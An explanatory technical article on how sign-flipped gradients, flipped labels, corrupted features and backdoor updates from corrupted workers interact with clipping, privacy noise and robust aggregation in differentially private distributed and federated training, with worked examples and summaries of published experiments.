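# How corrupted workers affect differentially private distributed training: flipped gradients, flipped labels and corrupted features

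## Private distributed training and the ways a worker can corrupt it

In distributed training, many computers, called workers, fit one machine-learning model together. Each works on its own share of the data, and a central server combines their results. The workers may be machines in one datacenter, a handful of hospitals, or a very large number of phones. When the data stay with their owners and the workers send only calculated results, the setup is called federated learning, and the workers are called clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual scale as 2 to 100 workers when they are organisations and up to ten billion when they are devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round.

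The results that workers send to the server can reveal the data they were computed from. They can also be wrong, because of a fault or sabotage. Differential privacy limits what the results reveal by adding random noise. Robust aggregation limits the harm from wrong results by replacing the server's plain average with a rule that a minority of workers cannot shift very far. The two methods are hard to combine because robust rules depend on honest results being similar, and the noise makes them less so.

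### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts a given record. The gradient of the loss is a list as long as θ that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way makes the model a little better on that record. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps on random samples of the data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, lay out the distributed version as a loop:

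1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to all n workers.
2. Each worker i draws a sample from its own data and computes the gradient gᵢ.
3. Each worker sends gᵢ back.
4. The server combines the gradients and updates the model.

With a plain average, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training a model across phones takes 500 to 10,000 such rounds by Avent and colleagues' estimate. Variants differ in what travels. In federated learning a worker often takes several steps on its own data and sends the total change, and in some robust methods it sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. In the federated case the server never sees the records, so it has no direct way to check whether a message is the right answer to the question it asked.

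### Differential privacy

Keeping data at home does not keep them secret. A curious party who watches the gradients and the intermediate models can infer sensitive facts about a worker's data and sometimes reconstruct whole records, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, point out. Differential privacy puts a ceiling on how far any output can depend on one entry in the data. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single entry, and for any set S of possible outputs,

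Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one entry can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small slack δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is close to 3,000. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Abadi and colleagues advise a δ below one divided by the number of records. Their guarantee for one record holds even if an adversary controls some or all of the other records. Corrupted data can therefore ruin the model's accuracy without weakening the privacy protection of an honest record.

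The private version of SGD, DP-SGD, changes the round in two places. It first clips every record's gradient g to a maximum length C:

ḡ = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, and with C = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Its direction survives and its length does not. Gradients already shorter than C pass unchanged. The procedure then adds Gaussian noise to the sum over a batch of B records:

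g̃ = (ḡ₁ + … + ḡ_B + z) / B, where z is drawn from N(0, σ²C²) in every coordinate

and takes its step along −g̃. The noise scales with C because C is the most that one record can contribute to the sum. A generous threshold therefore costs noise, and a tight one distorts more of the gradients. The recipe has aged well: *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on verifying private training in hardware, gives the same formulas ten years later.

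Every round spends some of the budget, and somebody has to keep the account. Abadi and colleagues' main technical contribution was a tighter way of adding up, the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss and not only its worst case. In their example each round samples 1% of the records, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 rounds. The older composition theorem certifies ε ≈ 9.34 for that run, and the moments accountant certifies ε ≈ 1.26 for the same noise. Their theorem also shows how the noise has to grow. For a sampling fraction q and T rounds it is enough that

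σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant c, so halving ε doubles the noise, and so does quadrupling the number of rounds. Accountants have multiplied since then, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists several that generalise or replace the original. The same survey still reports that DP-SGD often degrades accuracy significantly. Any loss from corrupted workers comes on top of that one.

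### One record or one whole worker

The definition does not specify what counts as an entry. In record-level privacy, D and D′ differ by one record, such as an image or a sentence. In worker-level privacy, which Avent and colleagues call user-level, they differ by all the data one worker holds. Record-level protection suits a hospital, where each record describes a different patient, while worker-level protection suits a phone, where thousands of records describe the same person. The worker-level guarantee is stronger at equal ε, so an ε of 3 means different things in studies that protect different units.

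The choice also determines what gets clipped. Worker-level training clips each worker's whole update, so if the server does the clipping, no worker can contribute an update with norm above C. Record-level training clips the gradient of each record, which only the worker can do in a federated system. A worker that ignores instructions can skip this clipping and send an update of any norm, unless the server also limits the norm of what it receives.

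### Who adds the noise

With server-side noise, workers send their raw gradients to a trusted server, which combines them and adds noise once. This protects the training data from outsiders who see the model, but not from a server operator who inspects the gradients or from anyone who breaks into the server.

With worker-side noise, each worker clips and adds noise before it sends anything. Allouah and colleagues study this setting assuming an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure but may try to learn what it can from the messages. They require each honest worker's whole exchange with the server to satisfy differential privacy on its own. If a worker holds one record, this amounts to local differential privacy, the strictest common form.

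Removing the trusted server makes the average gradient noisier. Suppose n workers each send a gradient of length at most C, and the privacy target requires noise of standard deviation σC. A trusted server adds that noise once to the sum, so the average has noise of standard deviation σC/n. If every worker adds the same amount instead, the independent noises partly cancel, and the average has noise of standard deviation σC/√n. With 100 workers, that is ten times as much. Large populations make up for the extra noise, and Avent and colleagues note that the local deployments by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Snap all rely on very many reports, up to a billion in Snap's case.

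For corruption, the more important difference is whether noise is added before the gradients reach the server. A trusted server receives individual gradients without noise, so it can compare them, discard the outliers and add noise to the rest. An untrusted server receives noisy messages and has to find the corrupted ones among honest ones that already look erratic. A corrupted worker need not add any noise. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when the server is trusted, and they prove that the two conflict when it is not, so a result from one setting is poor evidence about the other.

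Distributed differential privacy lies between the central and local models. Each worker adds a little noise, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only the total to the server. This recovers much of the accuracy lost in the local model without requiring a trusted server. But secure aggregation also hides the individual messages that a robust rule would need to compare, and Avent and colleagues list combining the two as an open problem.

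### What a corrupted worker sends

A record (x, y) consists of features x, such as the pixels of an image, and a label y, and g(x, y) is the gradient an honest worker would compute from it. The corruption ratio is the fraction of workers that are corrupted or, in some studies, the fraction of gradients in a batch that are corrupted.

**Sign flip.** The worker computes the right gradient and sends its negative, sometimes enlarged:

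message = −λ · g(x, y), with λ ≥ 1

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses λ = 1, and Li and colleagues use λ = 4. The message pushes the model up the loss instead of down. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the attack takes no knowledge of the other workers, which makes it about the easiest attack for anyone who controls what a worker sends. Flipping the whole gradient takes something systematic, such as a misplaced minus sign in a worker's code, or malice. *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) likens the attack to faults in which bits arrive wrongly at the server, but the likeness is loose. Computers store the sign of each number in a single bit, so a stray bit error reverses only one coordinate among perhaps millions.

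**Label flip.** The worker follows the procedure faithfully but trains on wrong labels:

message = g(x, y′), with y′ ≠ y

Wrong labels may be assigned by a fixed rule or at random. With L classes numbered from 0, the usual fixed rule is y′ = L − 1 − y. For the ten digits of the MNIST handwriting dataset this gives 9 − y, so every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 an 8, and no digit keeps its own label. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) instead has corrupted workers replace the labels of a random subset of their records with random ones. Workers who follow the fixed rule all make the same swaps, so their gradients reinforce one another, while the gradients from random labels point in many directions and largely cancel. Ordinary mislabelling usually looks more like the random kind. Avent and colleagues give the example of a user who accidentally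 marks a recommendation as irrelevant. A consistent swap suggests that someone changed the labels deliberately or misread the labelling table in reverse order.

**Feature corruption.** The labels stay right and the inputs go wrong:

message = g(x + ξ, y), with ξ some disturbance

Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release*, draw ξ from N(0, 100), which in the usual notation means a standard deviation of 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the picture is no longer visible. Real disturbances are mostly milder. Avent and colleagues mention upscaled output from low-resolution cameras, and preprocessing bugs that invert the pixels, which a server without access to the images cannot detect directly. An attacker may go further and train on unrelated data. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated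 Learning*, list data from entirely different domains and plain random noise as known forms of data poisoning.

Wang and colleagues use "gradient corruption" to mean adding N(0, 100) noise to the true gradient, not flipping its sign. The added noise has mean zero, so it tends to average out over many workers and rounds, whereas a flipped gradient points the wrong way every time. A test with this noise therefore doesn't show whether a system withstands sign flips. Li and colleagues test sign flips separately from "Gaussian attacks", in which the message is only noise.

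A worker can also enlarge its update under any of these corruptions. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* describes the extreme case for label flipping. If the other workers have nearly converged and the server's learning rate is 1, a corrupted worker that multiplies its update by n cancels the division by n in the average, and its own model becomes the next global model. Clipping at the server prevents this enlargement but does not remove the corruption.

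### The Byzantine model

Flipped signs, flipped labels and corrupted features are specific kinds of corruption. In the more general model, which computer scientists call Byzantine, a corrupted worker may send anything. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adopts a version in which these workers may know everything about the system and the learning algorithm, and may collude. The model also covers accidental faults, including crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels, because a guarantee that holds for every possible message holds for accidental ones. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as extremely harsh and also as the "gold standard" of distributed computing. The model does require Byzantine workers to be a minority, because no procedure can tell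 which workers to trust when half or more are Byzantine.

This model covers label flips and feature corruption, because a Byzantine worker could directly send any message that bad data would produce. Avent and colleagues make this point and conjecture that controlling messages is strictly more powerful than controlling data, but they knew of no formal proof. One difference in private training is that a worker with bad data still clips its gradients and adds noise, while a Byzantine worker can skip either step.

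An experiment with sign flips provides evidence only about that corruption, while a theorem about Byzantine workers covers every corruption within its assumptions but is pessimistic about ordinary faults.

### Average, median and trimmed mean

Li and colleagues show how little it takes to break the average. One Byzantine worker that knows the other gradients sends the negative of their sum, the total comes to zero, and the model stops learning. Many robust rules start from a pair of older statistical ideas, and Yin and colleagues define both coordinate by coordinate:

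- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each coordinate of the gradient, the middle value among the n workers.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops, for each coordinate, the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest.

In an example with five workers and a one-coordinate gradient, four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The fifth would send 1.0 if honest, but it may be corrupted. With β = 0.2, the trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values.

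| The fifth worker sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1.0 (sign flip) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| −4.0 (sign flip, enlarged fourfold) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| −1,000 (Byzantine) | −199.20 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The average has no floor. The median and the trimmed mean both move a little and then stop, however extreme the fifth message becomes. They do move, though, and a robust rule bounds the influence of a corrupted worker without abolishing it. Yin and colleagues prove that some of this cost is unavoidable. With n workers, m records on each and a Byzantine fraction α, no method can bring the error for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) below the order of

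α/√m + 1/√(nm)

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more workers join, but the first term does not shrink if the fraction of corrupted workers stays the same. The trimmed mean attains this rate up to logarithmic factors, and the median attains it when each worker has enough data.

The trimmed mean protects only against as many corrupted workers as it trims. If two of the five workers send −4.0 while the others send 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, it drops one −4.0, keeps the other and returns −0.67, while the median is still 0.9. Wang and colleagues' similarly named trimmed sum is a different rule that ranks whole gradients by length and discards the longest. This removes a flipped gradient that has been enlarged, but one that has only been flipped is as long as the honest gradient it came from. With the numbers −1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the rule discards the honest 1.2 and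 averages the rest to 0.45, which is worse than the plain average.

Privacy noise complicates these rules whether the server or the workers add it. When the server adds it, the amount needed depends on how far one entry can move the result in the worst case. Suppose clipping keeps every value between −1 and 1, and of five workers, two send −1 and two send 1. If the fifth changes from −1 to 1, the average moves by 0.4 and the median by 2, so the median needs five times the noise for the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which does not work well for the coordinate-wise median in high dimensions. When the workers add the noise, outliers no longer stand out. If each of the five adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, a message of −4.0 looks ordinary, and the median of the five messages is about a fifth noisier than their average. Rules that treat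 the gradient as a whole vector, such as Allouah and colleagues' SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), partly address that problem.

Even without noise, honest workers' gradients can differ because their data differ. The extent of this difference is called heterogeneity. Li and colleagues built a severe case by giving each pair of workers the images of a single digit. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum (which picks the one gradient closest to its neighbours) all failed when 8 of the 20 workers were corrupted and each copied the message of one honest worker. If only one honest worker holds the sevens, its gradient looks much like a corrupted one under a rule that favours the majority.

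## What clipping and privacy noise do to corrupted contributions

In the easiest case to calculate, a trusted server clips every message to length C, takes the plain average and adds noise once. Suppose also that each of the n workers holds one copy of the same record, so every honest worker sends the same gradient g. The results are idealised, because real workers differ and real gradients change from round to round, but they help separate the damage done by corruption from the damage done by noise.

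### Sign flips

If a fraction a of the workers send −g, the average becomes

(1 − a) · g + a · (−g) = (1 − 2a) · g

For each flipped worker, the server loses two contributions, the worker's own and the honest one it cancels. The gradient therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its size at 10% corruption, 0.6 at 20%, and zero at 50%. Below 50% it still points in the right direction, so without privacy noise the server could compensate for 20% corruption by making its steps 1.7 times as long.

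Longer steps do not help when there is privacy noise, because they enlarge the noise too. Flipping signs does not change the noise, which depends on C, σ and n. For example, with 100 workers, σ = 1, a model with 10,000 parameters and honest gradients of length C, the noise has a standard deviation of C/100 in each coordinate and a total length of about C. If all the workers are honest, the signal is as long as the noise, and the update points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient. If 20 workers flip their gradients, the signal shrinks to 0.6C while the noise stays the same, and the angle grows to about 59 degrees.

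Training for longer does not help either if the privacy budget is fixed. Over T rounds, the signal grows in proportion to T. Independent noise of a fixed size would grow only in proportion to √T, but by Abadi and colleagues' formula, the noise in each round must also grow with √T to keep the same ε. The total noise therefore grows in proportion to T, and the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. Using 1.7 times as many workers (with the same share corrupted) or an ε 1.7 times as large does restore the ratio. In this simple model, a 20% rate of sign flips reduces the ratio as much as cutting ε from 5 to 3.

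Sampling makes the number of corrupted workers vary from round to round. If the server draws 20 workers a round from a large population in which 20% are corrupted, it gets four corrupted workers on average. In about one round in 400, it gets ten or more, and the average contribution vanishes or points the wrong way.

A corrupted worker may also enlarge its message to −λg. Without clipping, the average is (1 − a − aλ) · g. If a = 20% of workers are corrupted, this average is zero at λ = 4 and reversed for larger λ. Clipping limits the message's length to C, so λ can be at most C divided by the length of g. When honest gradients are as long as C, λ can be at most 1, so the attacker can't reduce the factor below 0.6 by enlarging its message.

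That protection weakens as training goes on. Honest gradients usually shrink as the model improves, while C often stays fixed, so a corrupted worker has more and more room to enlarge. Training stalls when the honest gradients have shrunk to

‖g‖ = a · C / (1 − a)

For a = 20%, this is a quarter of C. At that point, the corrupted fifth of workers, sending messages of length C, exactly cancels out the honest four fifths.

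*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment consistent with this account of clipping. Corrupted workers trained on flipped labels or on images with a hidden trigger, then multiplied their updates by 1, 50 or 100 before sending them to a server that clipped them and added noise. The multiplier made little difference to how well the attacks worked, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the clipping.

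### Flipped labels

For a flipped label the corrupted gradient depends on how good the model already is. Logistic regression shows this clearly. The model gives a probability p that a record x has label 1, and the gradient of its loss is

(p − y) · x

Suppose the true label is 1 and x has length 1. An honest worker sends (p − 1) · x, and a worker whose label was flipped to 0 sends p · x.

Early in training, when p = 0.5, the two messages are −0.5x and 0.5x, and the label flip is exactly a sign flip. Later, when p = 0.9, the honest message is −0.1x and the flipped one is 0.9x, which is nine times as long and points the opposite way. The model has nearly learned the record, so correct labels give it little to do while a wrong label looks like a large error. If 20% of the workers have flipped labels, the unclipped average is

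0.8 · (−0.1x) + 0.2 · (0.9x) = 0.10x

The sign is now wrong, and the next step makes the model less sure of a correct answer.

Clipping at C = 0.1 leaves the honest messages unchanged and shrinks the flipped ones to 0.1x. The average becomes −0.08x + 0.02x = −0.06x, which again points the same way as the honest majority. Without corruption, the average would be −0.10x, so 0.6 of it remains, the same fraction as for a sign flip.

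Without clipping, the average gradient is 0.8 · (p − 1) · x + 0.2 · p · x = (p − 0.8) · x, so the model settles at p = 0.8, where the gradient is zero. The flipped labels have moved the optimum from p = 1 to p = 0.8, which is the correct prediction when 80% of the labels are 1. With clipping, the stalling formula above gives the balance point, because 1 − p is the length of the honest gradient.

| Clipping threshold C | Average gradient at p = 0.9 | Where training settles |
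|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10x (wrong direction) | p = 0.800 |
| 0.5 | +0.02x (wrong direction) | p = 0.875 |
| 0.2 | −0.04x | p = 0.950 |
| 0.1 | −0.06x | p = 0.975 |

All four models would still label the record correctly, since p stays above 0.5. In this example, a 20% flip rate lowers the models' confidence but not their accuracy. Accuracy falls when the margin is smaller, as it is when a record resembles both classes or when corrupted workers hold most of the records in its group.

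Tight clipping limits both the flips and the noise, and it has no apparent drawback in this example because all the records are identical. In real data, some correct records have long gradients because they are rare or difficult. Clipping shortens these just as it shortens mislabelled ones, since the server limits influence by length alone and cannot tell an unusual record from a wrong one. For example, a correctly labelled record at p = 0.1 would contribute −0.9x, and a threshold of 0.1 would discard eight ninths of that correction.

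### Noisy features

Heavy noise in the features produces long gradients with hardly any common direction. Wang and colleagues used noise with standard deviation 10 on images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. This noise has a length of about 10 × √784 = 280, while the image has a length of at most 28. In logistic regression the gradient is a multiple of the input, so the corrupted gradient points almost exactly along the noise. Two random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/28, so the corrupted gradient barely points along the true gradient or against it.

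Without clipping, a random vector sent by a corrupted worker could be ten times as long as the longest possible honest message. Clipping cuts its length to C. If 200 of 1,000 workers are corrupted, their random vectors largely cancel and add up to a vector of length about √200 · C, or 14C. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.014C, compared with 0.8C for the honest signal and 0.028C for the privacy noise at σ = 1, so the corrupted workers do about as much harm as if they had dropped out.

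The direction is nearly random but has a small bias. Suppose the true label is 1. If the noise raises the model's score, p is close to 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes. If the noise lowers the score, p is close to 0, the gradient is long, and the step adds to θ a vector that points against θ. For label 0, the gradient is long when the noise raises the score, and the step again points against θ. On average, the corrupted records therefore pull the weights towards zero, but in this example the pull is about 0.003C, which is negligible.

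The bias can be larger because a deep network may respond to all noisy images in much the same way, which would align their gradients. Since clipping limits each contribution to C, a fifth of the workers can still move the average by at most 0.2C. In the worst case, this directly opposes the honest workers' 0.8C and leaves 0.6C, as with sign flips. Corrupting the features of 20% of workers should therefore leave between 0.6 and 0.8 of the signal, probably close to 0.8. Accuracy does not follow from the signal in any simple way, but Wang and colleagues measured it in trained networks for corrupted labels, features and gradients.

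### A guarantee for a few corrupted entries

Differential privacy also gives a guarantee against corruption that needs no assumption about identical workers, because a corrupted entry is simply a changed entry. For k corrupted entries, a limit follows from changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, so after k changes

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

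This property, called group privacy, holds for every kind of corruption. If the privacy guarantee protects whole workers and the server does the clipping, it holds whatever the corrupted workers send. If it protects single records, it covers only altered data, so Xie and colleagues assume that workers with bad records still run the private training procedure correctly. If workers add the noise themselves, the guarantee fails for a corrupted worker that skips the clipping and the noise.

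The guarantee is useful when only a few records are corrupted. Suppose ε = 0.1 and training on clean data produces a useless model 1% of the time. Five corrupted records can multiply that risk by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises it to at most about 1.7%.

However, the factor grows exponentially with the number of corrupt records, k. At ε = 1 it is 2.7 for one record, 148 for five and 22,026 for ten. The second term also grows, and with δ = 10⁻⁵ it passes 1 at thirteen records. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality then always holds and gives no guarantee. If 10% of a dataset of 60,000 records is corrupt, k is 6,000 and the factor at ε = 1 has 2,606 digits. Reducing the factor to 2.7 would require an ε of 1/6,000 and 6,000 times the noise.

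*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) was the first paper to apply this to attackers. It measures an attack by a score, averaged over the privacy noise, that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. For δ = 0, the paper proves that altering k records can divide this score by at most e^(kε), so an attacker who wants to divide it by τ must alter at least log(τ)/ε records. At ε = 0.1, halving the score takes at least 7 records and dividing it by ten takes at least 24. At ε = 1, these lower bounds drop to 1 and 3. Similarly, an attacker who wants to raise the model's loss can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

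Ma and colleagues then attacked private learners to test how close an attack could get to the limit. Their attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn. It picks k records and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise the expected cost. On 317 artificial points, with private logistic regression at ε = 0.1, altering 10 points did not reduce the cost significantly, although the theorem would have allowed a reduction by a factor of 2.7. Larger attacks worked on two other datasets. On medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again at ε = 0.1, an attacker allowed up to 100 changes made the learner favour "normal" for a cluster of ten patients with abnormal vertebrae. On 1,598 wines, with private ridge regression at ε = 1, altering 100 records (6.3%) substantially raised the predicted quality of a chosen bad wine.

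The attacks became stronger as Ma and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, consistent with the theorem, but a gap between attack and limit remained in all their tests. They suggest that the limit may be too pessimistic, because it is based only on the privacy property and not on how the learner works, or that their attacks may not have been the best possible. Their learners were also simpler than those in distributed training. One adds noise to the loss function before fitting the model, the other adds it to the finished model, and neither clips gradients. The results show that privacy noise alone does not stop an attacker with 6% of the data, but Ma and colleagues did not test DP-SGD.

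### Clipping and noise tested as a defence

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) directly tested how differential privacy affects backdoor attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. The results show how clipping and noise act on a corrupted update that the attacker has enlarged to dominate the average. They bear only indirectly on sign flips and ordinary label flips, because a backdoor attacker tries to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

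In the main test, 2,400 workers each held 100 images of handwritten digits. The server used 24 workers per round for 300 rounds, and one of the 24 was always the attacker. The attacker turned one corner pixel white in its images and labelled them all 0.

| Defence | Triggered images misclassified | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
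| Clipping at 5, with a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Server-side noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Server-side noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Worker-side noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Worker-side noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone, but that depends on the clipping threshold. Their summary compares the private methods with clipping at 5. Clipping at 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as server-side noise at ε = 3 and kept accuracy about 12 points higher. Noise does help when the threshold is loose. Adding a little to clipping at 5 lowered the backdoor's success rate from 37% to 16%. Noise also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the attacker wanted the model to classify red cars as cats. Clipping alone cut that backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%,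 clipping with a little noise cut it to 14%, and server-side noise at ε = 2.8 cut it to 8%, with 78% accuracy on normal images.

The attack alone lowered accuracy on normal digits from 94% to 92%, while the strong server-side noise lowered it to 78%. Someone who already needs the noise for privacy gets the protection against backdoors without losing any more accuracy, but for someone adding noise only as a defence, it reduced this accuracy far more than the attack did.

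The defence was weaker against more attackers. With 100 workers who all took part in every round, 10 of them attackers, server-side noise at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 67% to 20%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal digits from 98% to 82%. Worker-side noise helped only if the attackers added it too. When only the honest workers added it, the backdoor succeeded more often than it did without differential privacy.

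### Predictions that no small group can change

Group privacy can also yield a certificate, a proof that no attack by fewer than K workers can change a particular prediction. Xie and colleagues derived one for worker-level privacy with server-side noise.

The random noise makes every training run produce a slightly different model. Let F₁ be the average confidence of these models in the most likely class for some test image, and F₂ their average confidence in the runner-up, both without corruption. By group privacy, k corrupted workers can at worst divide F₁ by e^(kε) and multiply F₂ by e^(kε), apart from the terms in δ. The prediction is safe as long as the two do not cross, which gives

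K = 1/(2ε) · log[ (F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

When δ is negligible, this is log(F₁/F₂) / (2ε). With ε = 0.5 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, K is 2.2, so two corrupted workers cannot change the prediction. Raising the confidence to 0.99 against 0.01 increases K only to 4.6, because K depends on the logarithm of the ratio between them. Halving ε would double K if the confidences stayed the same, but they usually don't, because a smaller ε adds noise and makes the model less certain. The best ε for certificates is therefore an intermediate one. Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy always raised the lowest loss an attacker could achieve, as in Ma and colleagues' theorem, but beyond a point reduced the number of certified predictions.

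In distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones with 200 workers, that point was near ε = 0.63. The models were 97% accurate, and no prediction could withstand more than about 4 corrupted workers, or 2%. Better training would hardly have raised this limit, because with δ = 0.0029 the formula gives K = 4.5 even for a model with complete confidence in the right answer. The certificates were weaker when the workers' data differed more, because the private models were less accurate. With record-level privacy at ε ≈ 0.4, the same method could certify predictions against about 12 altered images in a training set of about 12,700.

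Xie and colleagues report both certified and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and birds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the models classify correctly and that have a certificate for the given number of corrupted workers. In the measured attacks, the corrupted workers trained on flipped labels and multiplied their updates by 100.

| Corrupted workers, of 200 | Certified, ε = 0.32 | Measured, ε = 0.32 | Certified, ε = 0.77 | Measured, ε = 0.77 | Measured, plain average without clipping or noise |
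|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5% | 85.7% | 17.65% | 87.8% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 21.85% | 84.95% | 1.4% | 87.85% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 85.35% | 0% | 87.3% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 85.6% | 0% | 86.75% | 51.2% |

With ten corrupted workers, the plain average does no better than guessing between the two classes. The private models lose almost no accuracy, but their certified accuracy is zero. The proof can't guarantee any accuracy here because it has to cover every conceivable attack and uses nothing about the training except ε and δ, but that doesn't show that a successful attack exists. The steady measured accuracy is evidence about only one attack, which depends on enlarging the corrupted contributions, and clipping removes that enlargement. The coordinate-wise median, without any privacy noise, kept its accuracy at about 87.6% or better in the same tests. The ten corrupted workers were also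 only 5% of the 200, well below the 20% in the calculations above.

Certificates also weaken the privacy guarantee. The server has to estimate the average confidences by training many models on the same data, and each model adds its own ε to the total. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for their main certificates. They also trained a smaller set of 70 at ε = 0.145 each, for a total of about 10, and could certify predictions against up to 4 corrupted workers at a confidence level of 80%. These models told aeroplanes from birds only 64% of the time.

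Part of the weakness comes from summarising the privacy of a whole training run with one pair (ε, δ). The same run satisfies the definition for a curve of pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε, and using only one pair discards the rest. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the entire curve and treats added and removed records separately. For DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gives higher certified accuracy than earlier accounting. The method also extends to attackers who alter the test image as well as the training data, if the server adds noise to test images too.

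The paper plots certified accuracy against the number of changed records, and its settings allow a rough estimate of how many changes a prediction can withstand. The CIFAR-10 models train for 8 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, with σ = 3. At this noise level, according to the paper, each round behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ divided by the sampling rate. Under that approximation, an image on which 99% of the trained models agree is safe against about 48 added or removed records. Xie and colleagues' formula, with the pair ε ≈ 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁵ that fits the same run, gives about 15. Using the full curve triples the number, but 48 records are only 0.1% of the training set.

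The 2026 paper also corrects an error in the DP-SGD certificate of Liu and colleagues (2023). They assumed that a group of r changed records can move the sum of the clipped gradients no further than one record can. The group can move it r times as far, so noise of σ protects against r changed records only as well as noise of σ/r would protect against one. The original certificates therefore overstated robustness, and did so more for larger groups.

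## An experiment comparing corrupted labels, features and gradients under privacy

In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers with differential privacy while corrupting a share of the labels, images or gradients, and measured the resulting accuracy. Their server was trusted and added the noise itself, so their results can be used to check the calculations above. No replication seems to have been published. The experiment's main purpose was to show that a new method of private training beats a simpler one, and the comparison between kinds of corruption is a by-product. Both methods discard some of the gradients, and which ones they discard explains many of the odder results.

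### Trimming by length

Both methods use the trimmed sum, a rule from *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning* (Gupta, Liu and Vaidya, 2020), which studies training without privacy. The server drops the F longest gradients and adds up the rest, where F is its estimate of the largest possible number of corrupted gradients. The rule takes little computation, since the server only has to compute and sort the gradients' lengths. In tests with 40 workers, a round took 0.57 seconds with the trimmed sum, compared with 0.90 for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and 2.2 for a version of Krum.

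A corrupted gradient of ordinary length survives this rule whatever its direction. Gupta and colleagues can therefore guarantee convergence only when the corrupted share is small. For a bowl-shaped loss, the limit is

f/n < λ / (2λ + μ)

where f of the n workers are corrupted, λ is the curvature of the bowl in its flattest direction and μ is the curvature in its steepest. A perfectly round bowl has μ = λ and tolerates up to a third. If the steepest direction curves ten times as sharply as the flattest, the limit falls to a twelfth, or about 8%.

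Wang and colleagues apply the rule to single records, so each gradient in a batch comes from one image. They also clip gradients before ranking them, which shortens every gradient longer than C to exactly C. A noise vector that was a thousand times too long then ties with an honest gradient that was slightly too long. If more than F gradients tie this way, the ranking does not determine which of them to drop.

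### Propose, test, release

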